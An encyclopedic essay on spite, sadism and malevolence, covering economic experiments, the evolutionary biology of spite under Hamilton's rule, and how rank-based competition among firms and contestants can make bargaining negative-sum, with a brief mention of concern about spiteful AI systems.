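# Spite, sadism and malevolence as causes of negative-sum bargaining

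## What spite, sadism and malevolence mean, and when bargaining is negative-sum

Spite is the willingness to accept a loss in order to make someone else worse off. For example, a man might pay $1 to destroy $5 of his neighbour's money. He gains nothing except his neighbour's loss, and together they end up $6 poorer. Biologists, economists and psychologists have studied such behaviour, using different definitions. Since about 2020, a few researchers concerned about the long-term future have asked what would happen if people or AI systems with such preferences held a great deal of power. Much of the worry is about bargaining. Two parties who could both profit from a deal may fail to reach one if either minds the other's profit, and some deals that both parties like are terrible for a third party.

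People do behave like the man in the example, at least in experiments. Prediger, Vollan and Herrmann (2013), in *Resource scarcity, spite and cooperation*, studied 120 livestock herders in southern Namibia. Each herder could give up some income to push another herder's payoff below his own, and a third of them did. Karakostas, Tran and Zizzo (2022), in *Experimental Insights on Anti-Social Behavior*, pooled 93 studies with 22,200 participants and found that people destroyed others' income in about 30% of the decisions where they could, with no prospect of gaining money by it. The rate was 14% in games where players could punish each other and retaliate after a cooperation task, and 60% in "vendetta" games, where players take turns stealing from each other at a cost. The 30% is therefore an average over very different situations, not the share of people who are spiteful.

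### Spite in biology

In the 1960s the biologist W. D. Hamilton sorted social behaviour by its effects on the reproduction of the one who acts and the one on the receiving end:

| | Recipient gains | Recipient loses |
|---|---|---|
| **Actor gains** | Mutually beneficial | Selfish |
| **Actor loses** | Altruistic | Spiteful |

Gains and losses here are measured in offspring. *Altruism* (Foster, 2008) draws the table in terms of lifetime personal reproduction, and also counts as spite any harm that doesn't reduce the actor's own reproduction. Intentions don't matter to this definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism* makes this point about altruism, which biologists find in insects that presumably have no intentions, and the same point applies to spite.

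An act can be spiteful in the everyday sense but not in the biological one. A man who burns his neighbour's money is spiteful in the everyday sense, whatever happens next. But if the act earns him a reputation that frightens off rivals, and he raises more children as a result, a biologist would call it selfish. *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) describes such a benefit, in which others give way more readily to an agent who seems ready to accept large losses in a conflict. A taste for harming others could therefore evolve because it benefits those who have it. Whether evolution can also favour harm that never benefits the actor depends on Hamilton's rule, an inequality that compares an act's effect on the actor's own reproduction with its effects on the reproduction of others, weighted by their relatedness to the actor.

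### Harm as an end and harm as a means

Most harm that people do to each other is not spiteful in either sense, because the person doing the harm gains something from it. Prediger and colleagues cite the economist Edward Miguel's study of witch killings in rural Tanzania, where murders of elderly women from poor households increase after floods and droughts, and relatives typically do the killing. Prediger and colleagues interpret the motive as economic, since the victims are among the less productive members of households in extreme hardship. They designed their own game to exclude any such motive.

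Spite differs from harming someone for gain because a spiteful person would still want the harm if the gain were removed. Macé and colleagues accordingly define an agent as spiteful if, at least under some conditions, it is "intrinsically motivated to frustrate other agents' preferences". A state that jails thieves purely to reduce theft is not spiteful, because it would switch to a painless method if it found one that deterred theft just as well.

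The test is hard to run in practice. Karakostas and colleagues left out experiments where players can punish free riders but the free riders cannot strike back, because they saw no good way to separate nastiness from a wish to uphold cooperation. They also left out second-price auctions, in which the winner pays the second-highest bid. A bidder who knows he cannot win may push that price up out of malice or because he has misunderstood the rules.

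Macé and colleagues use a broad definition that includes vengefulness and hatred of particular groups. Economists tend to use a narrower one. In *The Economics of Fairness, Reciprocity and Altruism*, Fehr and Schmidt (2006) define a spiteful person as someone who always values others' payoffs negatively, however the money is distributed and however fairly the others have behaved. Several other motives can also lead people to burn money. In the table below, a "yes" to a question suggests the motive beside it.

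| Motive | What the person wants | Test question |
|---|---|---|
| Spite | The neighbour to have less | Would he pay to burn the money of a neighbour who is poorer than he is and never wronged him? |
| Sadism | The neighbour to suffer | Would he lose interest if the neighbour felt nothing? |
| Envy | The neighbour not to have more than he has | Does he stop caring, either way, once the neighbour is no richer than he is? |
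| Inequity aversion | Equal shares | Would he pay to help the neighbour if the neighbour were the poorer one? |
| Revenge | To hurt someone who hurt him | Would he spare an innocent neighbour, yet hit back at a guilty one he will never meet again? |
| Schadenfreude | Nothing he would act on; he enjoys the misfortune | Does he enjoy the loss but decline to pay anything to cause it? |
| Callous indifference | Something else, with the harm as a side effect | Would a trivial payment be enough to make him leave the neighbour alone? |

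Even specialists don't always distinguish these motives. Fehr and Schmidt report an experiment by James Andreoni and John Miller in which 23% of subjects reduced an opponent's payoff when the opponent was better off than they were. Fehr and Schmidt describe this behaviour as spiteful, but it may not be spiteful by their own definition, because someone who reduces another person's payoff only when that person is ahead may be envious or may just dislike unequal shares.

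### Putting a number on spite

A simple way to write down a spiteful preference is

*U* = *x* − *s* · *y*

where *x* is the agent's own payoff, *y* is the other's payoff and *s* is the spite weight. A purely self-interested agent has *s* = 0, and an altruist has a negative *s*. When the man pays 1 to destroy 5, his utility changes by −1 + 5*s*, so he does it if his spite weight is above 0.2. At *s* = 1 only the gap between the two of them matters to him. He is then maximising his relative payoff, meaning his own payoff minus the average payoff of his rivals (here there is only one).

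Levine (1998), in *Modeling Altruism and Spitefulness in Experiments*, used this form with the sign reversed, so that a negative coefficient on the opponent's payoff means spite. The coefficient lies between −1 and 1. He warned that it is meaningful only if everyone's utility is measured in the same units, and that a linear formula suits small stakes but not large ones.

Levine also found that a fixed weight does not fit how people play. His main evidence came from the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers a split of some money and a responder accepts or refuses. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. Levine used the refusals to work out how spiteful the population had to be. Proposers come from the same population, so he could also calculate how much they should demand, and they actually demanded substantially less. The model fit better when he let each player's weight depend on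 the opponent, with more goodwill towards people who seem altruistic and more ill will towards people who seem spiteful. A constant *s* is therefore best treated as a simplification that keeps the arithmetic manageable.

The formula also leaves out any moral cost people feel in being nasty. In *The Moral Costs of Nastiness*, Abbink and Herrmann (2009) ran a game in which two players with equal money could each pay to reduce the other's. In one version, there was a chance that the opponent's money would vanish anyway. This should make an agent with a fixed spite weight less willing to pay, since the payment would sometimes achieve nothing. Yet destruction went up significantly. Abbink and Herrmann had set out to test whether the moral cost of being nasty shrinks when the victim might have lost the money regardless. If that explains the increase, people usually feel more spite than they act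 on.

Inequity aversion needs a different formula. In their 1999 paper, Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, wrote the two-person case as

*U* = *x* − *α* · max(*y* − *x*, 0) − *β* · max(*x* − *y*, 0)

Here *α* measures how much a person minds being behind and *β* how much he minds being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assume that *β* is no larger than *α* and lies between 0 and 1. If the man with the match has these preferences and is well behind his neighbour, paying 1 to destroy 5 narrows the gap by 4, and he does it whenever *α* is above 0.25. With an *α* of 4, which Fehr and Schmidt think at least some people have, he would give up a dollar to destroy as little as $1.25 of a richer person's money. But if the two start out equal, burning the money costs him 1 and puts him ahead by 4, which he also dislikes, so he never does it, whereas a man with a spite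 weight above 0.2 does it from any starting point. Experimenters who want to isolate spite therefore start the players with equal amounts.

Fehr and Schmidt say they believe some people have a negative *β*, meaning they enjoy being ahead. They leave them out of the model because such people have almost no effect on the outcomes of the experiments in the paper. That is reasonable for their purpose, but it means a standard model of fairness excludes, by assumption, a preference that matters a great deal here.

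### Sadism and malevolence

Sadism means taking pleasure in another's suffering, which the neighbour's bank balance measures poorly. A sadist's utility looks more like *x* + *k* · *h*, where *h* is how much the victim suffers and *k* is how much the sadist enjoys it. If the neighbour is insured, or so rich that he never notices the missing 5, burning his money gives a sadist no pleasure. A sadist may also not mind the neighbour getting rich, whereas a spiteful person resents any gain. A person can also want others to suffer without enjoying it. *David Althaus's Shortform* contrasts sadists with ideological fanatics, who may believe it morally good to inflict extreme suffering on "wrongdoers".

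Malevolence, a disposition to disregard or harm others, is the broadest of these terms. Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, use it for people who clearly show at least some highly elevated "Dark Tetrad" traits (psychopathy, narcissism, Machiavellianism and sadism). They treat these traits as matters of degree. Many people flatter their bosses or enjoy a political opponent's minor mishap, but very few would enjoy watching torture. By this definition, a malevolent person can have a spite weight of zero. A callous man who ruins his neighbour because the neighbour is in the way gets no satisfaction from the ruin, and anyone who offers him enough can persuade him not to do it. Such an offer is much less likely to work on someone who wants the ruin itself.

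### Two ways to count a negative sum

The disagreement point of a negotiation is what each party gets if they reach no agreement. The bargaining range is the set of agreements that every party prefers to the disagreement point. A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. In an ultimatum game over $10, the disagreement point is zero for both players. If they care only about money, the bargaining range contains every split that gives each of them something, and each of those splits is a Pareto improvement on the disagreement point. But real responders refuse offers below 20% of the total with a probability of 0.4 to 0.6, according to Fehr and Schmidt's 2006 survey.

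Whether bargaining can be negative-sum, leaving people worse off in total, depends on what the total includes. The idea seems paradoxical because nobody has to accept a deal that is worse for him than no deal.

One way to judge whether bargaining is negative-sum is to count only the bargainers' own utilities, including spite. Barring mistakes, a voluntary deal then cannot be negative-sum, because each side prefers it to the disagreement point. If a responder with a spite weight of 0.25 is offered 1 dollar out of 10, accepting gives him 1 − 0.25 × 9 = −1.25 and refusing gives him zero, so he is better off refusing, even though the two lose 10 dollars they could have shared. Macé and colleagues make the same point about open conflict, where a spiteful agent minds the destruction of both sides' resources less because the other side's losses please him. But someone who first uses a threat to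 worsen the other's disagreement point can extract a "voluntary" deal that leaves the other worse off than if they had never met.

The other way is to count the welfare of everyone affected, including people who took no part in the bargaining. An outcome is negative-sum, in the sense that matters most for this subject, when it leaves that total lower than it would otherwise be. Suppose a sadistic ruler would get enjoyment worth 6 from tormenting a prisoner held by a neighbouring government, which does not care what happens to the prisoner. The ruler pays 3 for the handover. Each government is 3 better off, so the deal is within their bargaining range, neither has a reason to refuse it, and it is a Pareto improvement for the two of them. The prisoner loses 50, which brings the sum across all three to −44.

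Whether burning money in a laboratory experiment is negative-sum depends on who counts as affected. The experimenter keeps the money that subjects burn, so strictly speaking they have transferred it to him. Levine treats it as thrown away, assuming that the experimenter gets no benefit from it, and suggests checking this by giving the leftover money to another subject.

The total depends on whether it includes the pleasure of a spiteful or sadistic person. With spite, burning money is negative-sum either way, as long as nobody cares more about another's payoff than about his own. Levine assumes this, which keeps the spite weight below 1. If the man burning his neighbour's money has a spite weight of 0.5, he gains 1.5 in utility and the neighbour loses 5, for a sum of −3.5. Without his satisfaction, the sum is −6. Sadism has no such limit, so a large enough crowd that enjoyed the prisoner's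 torment could in theory outweigh his loss of 50. Anyone who finds that conclusion absurd has a reason to leave such pleasures out of the total.

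## How evolution can favour paying a cost to harm others

A gene that makes its carriers pay to harm others would seem certain to die out, since the carriers have fewer offspring than they could have had. But a gene spreads or dwindles according to how its carriers do compared with everyone else, and an animal that gives up one offspring can come out ahead if its competitors lose many. Hamilton's rule gives the condition under which a gene for a social act spreads:

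−*C* + *R* · *B* > 0

Here *C* is the number of offspring the actor loses by the act, *B* is the number the recipient gains, and *R* is their relatedness. Full siblings have a relatedness of 1/2, so a gene for helping them spreads when the recipient gains more than twice what the actor loses. In a spiteful act *C* is positive and *B* is negative, so a gene for spite can spread only if *R* is negative too.

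### Negative relatedness

Relatedness can drop below zero because biologists measure it against the population average. Patel, West and Biernaskie (2020), in *Kin discrimination, negative relatedness, and how to distinguish between selfishness and spite*, give the formula

*R* = (*Q* − *Q̄*) / (1 − *Q̄*)

where *Q* is the probability that actor and recipient carry identical copies of a gene. *Q̄* is the same probability for the actor and a random member of the whole population, including the actor itself.

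Take a population of *N* animals, each equally similar to all the others. A random draw picks the actor with probability 1/*N*, and the actor matches itself perfectly. Otherwise the draw picks another animal, which matches with probability *Q*. So

*Q̄* = 1/*N* + *Q* · (*N* − 1)/*N*

The top of the formula then comes to −(1 − *Q*)/*N* and the bottom to (1 − *Q*)(*N* − 1)/*N*. Dividing one by the other gives

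*R* = −1/(*N* − 1)

The actor pulls the average up by resembling itself, which leaves everyone else slightly below average.

In a group of five animals, *R* is −1/4. An act that lowers the actor's fitness by 1 and the victim's by *h* spreads if −1 + *h*/4 is above zero, so *h* must be more than 4. Counting offspring directly gives the same threshold. Suppose each of the five would have ten young, and one gives up one of its own to destroy four of a neighbour's. It now has 9 of the 45 young, the same one-fifth share it started with. If it destroys six instead, it has 9 of 43, or 20.9%.

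In a population of 1,001, the same act would have to destroy more than 1,000 young to make up for the actor's loss. The neighbour has only ten, so in a population of twelve or more, even wiping out its whole brood would not be enough. The actor alone bears the loss from acting, while everyone except the victim shares the benefit of having one fewer competitor. Populations small enough for the effect to be strong are also rare in nature because, as Hamilton recognised, they tend to go extinct. The economist Mark Schaffer later brought similar reasoning about finite populations into game theory.

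### When harm is only selfish

Patel and colleagues argue that harm of this kind is selfish rather than spiteful, because it raises the animal's own fitness, which they define as the number of its offspring that survive to adulthood. Suppose 50 young compete for five adult places, and 10 of them belong to one animal. It can expect one of its offspring to survive. If it gives up one offspring to destroy six of its neighbour's, it has 9 of the remaining 43 young and can expect 9/43 × 5, or about 1.05, to survive.

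Patel and colleagues apply the same argument to "super-territories", areas larger than an animal needs, which some biologists had explained as a spiteful way of keeping others from resources. In their model, territories evolve to a size of 1/(*aN*), where *a* is the number of offspring lost for each extra unit of territory. An earlier model that treated the behaviour as spite gave the same size. The disagreement is about whether the actor gains. In Patel and colleagues' model it does, because its offspring face less competition.

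For harm to be truly spiteful on this account, the actor has to direct it at particular victims. What matters is how similar the actor is to its victims (*Q*₁) compared with the bystanders who profit from the reduced competition (*Q*₂):

*R* = (*Q*₁ − *Q*₂) / (1 − *Q*₂)

If the actor harms others at random, victims and bystanders are equally similar to it, so *R* is zero. If *Q*₁ is 1/4 and *Q*₂ is 1/2, *R* is −1/2, and an act that lowers the actor's fitness by 1 spreads if it lowers the victim's by more than 2.

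This is Hamiltonian spite, which biologists explain by the actor's negative relatedness to the victim. Wilsonian spite, named after E. O. Wilson, is harm to one individual that helps a third party related to the actor. In the model, these are two descriptions of the same act. The animals compete for a fixed number of places, so the bystanders gain whatever the actor and victim lose. If the actor loses 1 and the victim loses 3, the bystanders gain 4. Weighted by similarity to the actor, which is 1/4 for the victim and 1/2 for the bystanders, the losses total 1 + 3/4 and the gain is 2, so the gene spreads.

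### The scale of competition

The bystanders get the whole benefit only if competition is local. A wasp larva that kills a rival inside a caterpillar leaves more food for the other larvae in that caterpillar. If the survivors instead competed with every wasp in the forest, most of the benefit would go to wasps from other caterpillars. The relevant *N* is therefore the number of individuals competing for the same resources, which can be tiny even in a very common species.

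Gardner and West (2004), in *Spite and the scale of competition*, showed that local competition favours spite and was an unstated assumption in many earlier models that produced spite. They also concluded that any attempt to distinguish Hamiltonian from Wilsonian spite must account for the scale of competition. Local competition disfavours altruism between relatives, because an animal that helps its brother gains little if the brother then competes with the rest of the family for the same food.

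Male fig wasps fight over females inside a single fig, and they fight much more fiercely as the number of males falls. Biologists have proposed this as an example of spite, but Patel and colleagues point out that if the males attack whoever is nearest, the fighting is better described as extreme selfishness, since the winner gets more females.

### Bacteria, wasps and fire ants

Bacteria provide some of the clearest candidates for spite. Nearly all of them make bacteriocins, toxins that kill competing bacteria. In species such as *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, a cell has to burst to release the toxin, and so dies. According to *Antagonistic interactions peak at intermediate genetic distance in clinical and laboratory strains*, the cell's clone-mates benefit because they usually carry a protein that makes them immune, and only a small fraction of them burst at any one time.

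According to the review *The adaptive evolution of virulence*, theory predicts that bacteriocin production should peak when the bacteria in an infection are moderately related, because at low relatedness too few clone-mates are present to benefit, and at high relatedness there are few other bacteria to kill. Inglis, Gardner and colleagues (2009), in *Spite and virulence in the bacterium Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, tested experimentally which social conditions favour toxin production and how it changes the harm the bacteria do to wax moth larvae. In a follow-up, *Spite and the Scale of Competition in Pseudomonas Aeruginosa*, Inglis, Roberts and colleagues (2011) varied relatedness and the scale of competition. As predicted, spiteful strains did better under local than global competition, and better at intermediate than at high relatedness.

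The infected animal may even benefit when its parasites kill each other. The review cites two experiments with bacteriocin-producing parasites in which fewer hosts died from mixed infections than from infections with a single strain. This fits the theory, since parasites that kill each other grow less.

The wasp *Copidosoma floridanum* commonly lays one male and one female egg in a caterpillar, and each egg divides into many genetically identical larvae. Most grow into adults that reproduce, but some become sterile soldiers. The female soldiers attack competing species and kill male embryos (Uka, Takahashi-Nakaguchi and colleagues, 2013, *Male soldiers are functional in the Japanese strain of a polyembryonic wasp*). A female soldier is genetically identical to her sisters but not to her brothers. Killing brothers leaves more food for the sisters, who need only a few males to mate with.

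Dunn, Dunn and colleagues (2014), in *Higher aggression towards closer relatives by soldier larvae in a polyembryonic wasp*, presented soldiers with siblings from crosses within a strain and between strains. The soldiers were more aggressive towards closer relatives. If low relatedness drove the killing, they should have been more aggressive towards less related brothers. The result counts against the idea that soldiers attack in proportion to genetic distance, but it doesn't refute Hamilton's rule.

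The fire ant *Solenopsis invicta* chooses its victims differently. Some colonies have one queen and others have several, and this difference is associated with a stretch of DNA that includes the gene *Gp-9*. *Current Status of a Model System* reports that ants in single-queen colonies carry only *B*-like versions of the gene, while multiple-queen colonies always include ants with *b*-like versions. In 1998 Laurent Keller and Kenneth Ross reported that workers carrying *b* kill queens that lack it when those queens begin to reproduce. Biologists call such a gene a greenbeard, meaning its carriers recognise one another and treat non-carriers differently.

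A greenbeard can favour spite even in a very large population. In the simplest case, where each animal has one copy of the gene and a fraction *p* of the population carries the greenbeard version, a carrier's relatedness to a non-carrier at that gene is −*p*/(1 − *p*). If half the animals carry it, relatedness is −1, so the harm only has to exceed the cost. If a tenth carry it, the harm must be more than nine times the cost, so the gene has trouble spreading when it is rare. How the ants recognise a *b* carrier is uncertain. *GP-9s Are Ubiquitous Proteins Unlikely Involved in Olfactory Mediation of Social Organization* argues that the protein made by *Gp-9* is unlikely to be involved in the sense of smell behind this behaviour.

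### Delayed selfishness or indirect altruism?

Sceptics argue that supposed examples of spite are selfish acts that benefit the actor later. *Investigating the effects of social information on spite in an online game* calls examples of spite in the evolutionary sense extraordinarily rare, partly because biologists can seldom rule out such a later benefit. This is a good objection to the fig wasp example. It fails for a bacterium that bursts, because the bacterium dies, and for a soldier larva, because it can never reproduce. However, a sterile soldier or worker ant also gives up no offspring by attacking. Its attack is spiteful only if we count its sterility as part of the cost, or if we use Foster's wider definition, under which harm that costs the actor nothing can be spite.

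Another objection is that the same acts are altruism towards relatives. *The territorial nature of aggression in biofilms* notes that making bacteriocins is cooperative towards the producer's clone-mates. For the wasps, the model in *Mass killing by female soldier larvae is adaptive for the killed male* predicts that killing about 94–98% of the males is best for the dead males' genes as well, because their surviving clone-brothers can fertilise the extra sisters. Field data fit this prediction quite well.

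Defenders of the term reply that the relatives gain only because someone else is harmed. In *How to distinguish altruism from spite*, Krupp (2013) argues that the two can be told apart even when one individual's gain must be another's loss, and proposes classifying acts by their primary effects. Patel and colleagues prefer to count the total effect on the actor, which is why they and Krupp disagree about super-territories. Both approaches classify the bursting bacterium as spiteful, because both it and its targets die. But the objectors are right that evolution favours the harm only because relatives nearby benefit from it. A bacterium with no clone-mates would gain nothing by killing its rivals.

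### How spite can produce fair offers

In *The evolution of fairness through spite*, Forber and Smead (2014) studied a simplified ultimatum game in which the proposer either splits the money evenly or keeps a larger share, which is 90% in their main example. Players take both roles, so there are four strategies. The table shows what each strategy earns from playing once as proposer and once as responder, where the amount at stake in each round is 1.

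| Strategy | Against greedy | Against spiteful | Against easygoing | Against strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Greedy** (offers 10%, accepts anything) | 1 | 0.1 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| **Spiteful** (offers 10%, refuses 10%) | 0.9 | 0 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| **Easygoing** (offers half, accepts anything) | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 | 1 |
| **Strict** (offers half, refuses 10%) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

When players meet at random, spiteful ones die out. In simulations, 71% of populations ended up entirely greedy and the rest became a mixture of the two fair strategies.

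Forber and Smead then added what they call negative assortment, where players meet others unlike themselves more often than they would by chance. A player meets someone with a different strategy with probability *r*, and otherwise meets someone at random. A responder who refuses an offer of 10% loses 0.1 and makes the proposer lose 0.9, so spiteful players can invade a greedy population once *r* is above 0.1/0.9, or 1/9. They then drive out the greedy players, but they can't drive out players who make fair offers, because a responder who refuses an even split loses as much as the proposer.

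At *r* = 0.15, no population stayed greedy. About 73% settled into a mixture of spiteful and easygoing players, and the average share of fair offers across all populations rose from 29% to 61%. With more negative assortment, at *r* = 0.3, that share fell to 44% because the mixtures contained more spiteful players. Making players meet their own kind more often, which usually helps cooperation, had almost no effect.

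The extra fair offers come with a lower average payoff. By Forber and Smead's formula, 54% of the players in the mixture at *r* = 0.15 are spiteful, and when two of them meet, they refuse each other's offers and both get nothing. The average payoff is about 0.76, compared with 1 in an all-greedy population, where nobody refuses an offer.

It is unclear how often real populations are like this. Forber and Smead note that a small population creates negative assortment of 1/(*N* − 1) by itself, because nobody plays against themselves. This exceeds 1/9 only in populations of fewer than ten. They suggest that encounters between human groups might create more, but their model takes *r* as given. Fulker, Forber and colleagues (2021), in *Spite is contagious in dynamic networks*, let the network of interactions change along with behaviour and found that this can also lead individuals to harm others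 at a loss to themselves.

### Chimpanzees and capuchins

Experiments with other primates test motive more directly. Jensen, Call and Tomasello (2007), in *Chimpanzees are vengeful but not spiteful*, gave captive chimpanzees a rope that collapsed a table with food on it. The chimpanzees almost never pulled it while they were eating from the table themselves. When the food was out of their reach, they collapsed the table no more often if another chimpanzee was eating from it than if nobody was. This comparison helps separate spite from frustration, which could make a chimpanzee pull the rope regardless of who was eating.

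In another condition, a second chimpanzee stole the food by sliding the table out of the first one's reach. The victims then collapsed the table half the time, according to Live Science's *The Bright Side of Spite Revealed*. They responded to theft, but not when another animal simply had food they could not get. *The nature of prosociality in chimpanzees* later found that chimpanzees were as likely to perform an action when it kept food from another chimpanzee as when it provided food, and that they soon lost interest in both. Chimpanzees that deprive others of food in such experiments may therefore be acting more from indifference than ill will.

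Capuchin monkeys behaved differently in a similar experiment at Yale. *Monkeys express spite toward those who have more* (Hathaway, 2016) reports that they collapsed a partner's table even when the partner had done nothing except have more food, and also when a human had handed the tray over, so the partner was not to blame. But Yale Alumni Magazine's *Spite and malice and monkeys* reports that the researchers acknowledged the monkeys may simply dislike inequality. Humans are more closely related to chimpanzees than to capuchins, so the two experiments give little support to the idea that people inherited spite from an ancestor shared with monkeys.

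### From genes to human motives

We can infer very little about what people want from Hamilton's rule, because it applies equally to bacteria, which want nothing. A gene that makes its carriers feel real spite can spread because it benefits them, just as the man's reputation for burning money benefits him by frightening off rivals.

The theory also doesn't fit the human experiments well. The Namibian herders and the students who destroy strangers' money in laboratories are not reducing the competition their relatives face. *Resolving selfish and spiteful interdependent conflict* notes that spite may need unusual conditions to evolve, but that people commonly believe another's gain is their loss. Someone who harms a rival only because of that belief would stop if he learned it was false, so he is not spiteful in the sense that matters for bargaining.

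The same behaviour can come from different motives. In *Fair and unfair punishers coexist in the Ultimatum Game*, Brañas-Garza, Espín and colleagues (2014) looked at how people who refuse low offers behave in a dictator game, where one player divides the money and the other has no say. Some of them shared fairly even though nobody could punish them for keeping the money. Others did not, and the researchers classify them as spiteful.

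## Why competition among a few rewards being ahead rather than doing well

Hamilton's rule is about genes, but competition among a few can favour harmful behaviour without them. Firms and governments often have only a few serious rivals. If those that do better than their rivals survive, expand or attract imitators, behaviour that hurts a firm or government slightly and its rivals badly can spread, even if it leaves all of them worse off.

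### Schaffer's test

Game theorists usually look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which nobody can raise his payoff by changing only his own choice. Evolutionary biologists look for a strategy that a mutant cannot displace. In an infinite population, any such strategy is also a Nash equilibrium, because one mutant has no noticeable effect on everyone else's payoffs. In a small population it does, and *Evolutionarily stable strategies for a finite population and a variable contest size* (Schaffer, 1988) adapts the biologists' concept to account for this.

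Suppose everyone uses the same strategy and one player switches to a different one. In a Nash equilibrium, the switcher earns no more than he did before, whereas under Schaffer's condition he earns no more than the others do after the switch. Gu, Hehenkamp and Leininger (2018) note in *Evolutionary Equilibrium in Contests with Stochastic Participation* that Schaffer's condition amounts to assuming that every player rationally maximises his relative payoff.

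Schaffer (1989), in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?*, used this idea against Milton Friedman's conjecture that economists can treat firms as profit-maximisers because other firms don't survive. Schaffer showed that the conjecture can fail when firms have market power. A firm that gives up some profit lowers its own chance of survival, but if it lowers its competitors' chances by more, it is still more likely to survive than they are.

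### Two firms in one market

Suppose two firms, A and B, sell the same product. The margin on each unit (price minus production cost) is 12 minus the firms' total output. Each firm's profit is its output times this margin.

| Situation | A makes | B makes | Margin | A earns | B earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartel | 3 | 3 | 6 | 18 | 18 |
| Nash equilibrium | 4 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| A expands from the Nash equilibrium | 5 | 4 | 3 | 15 | 12 |
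| Both maximise relative payoff | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A cuts back from 6 | 4 | 6 | 2 | 8 | 12 |

At the Nash equilibrium, neither firm can earn more by changing its own output. But if A produces 5 units instead of 4, its profit falls by 1 and B's falls by 4, so A moves ahead. The Nash equilibrium therefore fails Schaffer's test.

If A makes *a* and B makes *b*, A's lead over B is

(*a* − *b*)(12 − *a* − *b*) = (12*a* − *a*²) − (12*b* − *b*²)

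A controls only the first bracket on the right, which is largest when *a* is 6, whatever B does. Two firms that each maximise their lead therefore both produce 6 and earn nothing. If A then cuts its output to 4, it earns 8 instead of 0, but B earns 12. A process that rewards rank selects against the cut, even though it makes A richer.

This hurts the firms and helps their customers. If the margin is the amount above cost that buyers would pay for the last unit, buyers gain 18 under the cartel, 32 at the Nash equilibrium and 72 when both firms make 6. Adding the firms' profits brings the totals to 54, 64 and 72. In this example, then, rivalry over rank is negative-sum for the two firms but not for everyone affected.

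### Spending to win a prize

Customers don't gain when rivals compete by wasting resources. In a Tullock contest, competitors spend money to win a prize, and each one's chance of winning is its share of the total spending. Lobbying for a monopoly is a standard example. With two contestants and a prize of 100, each spends 25 at the Nash equilibrium and has an expected gain of 25. If one spends 30 instead, its expected gain falls to about 24.5, but its rival's falls to about 20.5.

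In *Evolutionary equilibrium in Tullock contests* (2003), Hehenkamp, Leininger and Possajennikov applied Schaffer's condition to these contests. In the example, the two contestants spend 50 each, which together equals the value of the prize. With *n* contestants, spending is *n*/(*n* − 1) times its Nash level, so ten contestants would spend 10 each instead of 9. Gu and colleagues also cite a result by Leininger that helps explain the extra spending. People who maximise relative payoff fight as hard as self-interested people would if the losers had to pay for the winner's prize.

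Total spending can even exceed the prize. If the chance of winning depends on spending raised to a power *r*, each of *n* contestants spends *r*/*n* times the prize. With two contestants, an *r* of 1.5 and a prize of 100, each spends 75, expects to lose 25, and could do better by staying out. In *Imitative Learning in Tullock Contests*, Sano (2009) argues that the imitation that supposedly leads to overspending is implausible for this kind of reason, because it can require people to act against their own interests. In *Altruism and Spite in Tullock Contest*, Milchtaich and Zahojay (2023) found that when contestants really do have spiteful preferences, mutual spite can only harm them.

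### Copying whoever is ahead

Firms can reach the same result without wanting to beat each other. In Vega-Redondo (1997), *The Evolution of Walrasian Behavior*, firms copy the output of whichever firm earned the most, and occasionally try something else. Suppose both firms in the example make 4 and A tries 5. A earns 15 and B earns 12, so B switches to 5 and both earn 10. If one then tries 6, it earns 6 and the other earns 5, so the other also switches to 6.

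When each firm produces 6 units, neither makes a profit, and neither firm copies the other's experiments. A firm that tries 7 loses more than its rival does. A firm that tries 3 earns 9, but its rival earns 18, so it goes back to 6. Copying whichever firm is doing best seems sensible, but when both firms do it, they eliminate their profits.

Schipper (2001), in *Submodularity and the Evolution of Walrasian Behavior*, extended the result to other games, including the use of shared resources, spending on political influence and a form of bargaining in which players demand shares of a sum. Apesteguia, Huck and colleagues found that the prediction fails if the firms' costs differ even slightly. Any outcome in which all the firms produce the same amount can then occur some of the time. In their experiment, however, the price still tended towards cost. Imitation may not last when people have time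 to learn, since Friedman, Huck and colleagues report that their subjects were attracted to it only at first.

This behaviour is not evidence of a spiteful motive, since an imitator might gladly produce less if he learned that doing so would make him richer.

### When rivals know that someone is spiteful

A spiteful preference can also raise a firm's own profit if others know about it and adjust. Suppose A has a spite weight of 1, so it produces 6 units whatever B does, while B cares only about its own profit. Knowing that A will produce 6, B does best by producing 3. The profit per unit is then 3, so A earns 18 and B earns 9. If both had been self-interested, each would have earned 16. A earns more by being spiteful because B responds by producing less.

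*The Strategic Advantage of Negatively Interdependent Preferences* (Koçkesen, Ok and Sethi, 1997) studies players who care about both their own payoff and how it compares with the average. In many games, including standard models of two firms choosing output, such a player earns more than a rival who cares only about his own payoff. Koçkesen and colleagues also show that a firm's owner can profit from paying a manager partly on relative performance, even if the owner cares only about money.

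The advantage shrinks when both sides try it. In the example, suppose each owner could choose a publicly known spite weight for his manager. If both chose 1/3, neither would gain by changing his choice. Each firm would then make 4.5 and earn 13.5, less than the 16 it would earn if both managers were self-interested. Each owner has a good reason to hire a somewhat spiteful manager, even though both would be better off if neither could.

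A spiteful player can also earn more than his rival but less than he would have earned without spite. In the Tullock contest, if one player has a known spite weight of 1 and the other is self-interested, the spiteful player spends about 44 and the other about 22. The spiteful player's expected gain is 22, compared with his rival's 11, but it would have been 25 if he weren't spiteful. An owner who wants to make money would not choose a spiteful manager for this contest, though selection by rank would still favour him.

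Koçkesen and colleagues also give a game in which a player who cares about rank can end up behind. Two players each choose to yield or press. If both yield, they get 10 each. If only one presses, he gets 15 and the other gets 5. If both press, they get 1 each. A player with a spite weight of 0.2, who subtracts 0.2 times the other's payoff from his own, would still yield if he expected the other to press, since 5 − 0.2 × 15 = 2 is better than 1 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.8. Mild spite may therefore gain him nothing and leave him with 5. With a weight above 2/7, about 0.29, he would press whatever the other did, and a self-interested opponent who knew this would yield, giving him 15. If his opponent is just as spiteful, both press and get 1 each.

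### What happens when preferences are hidden

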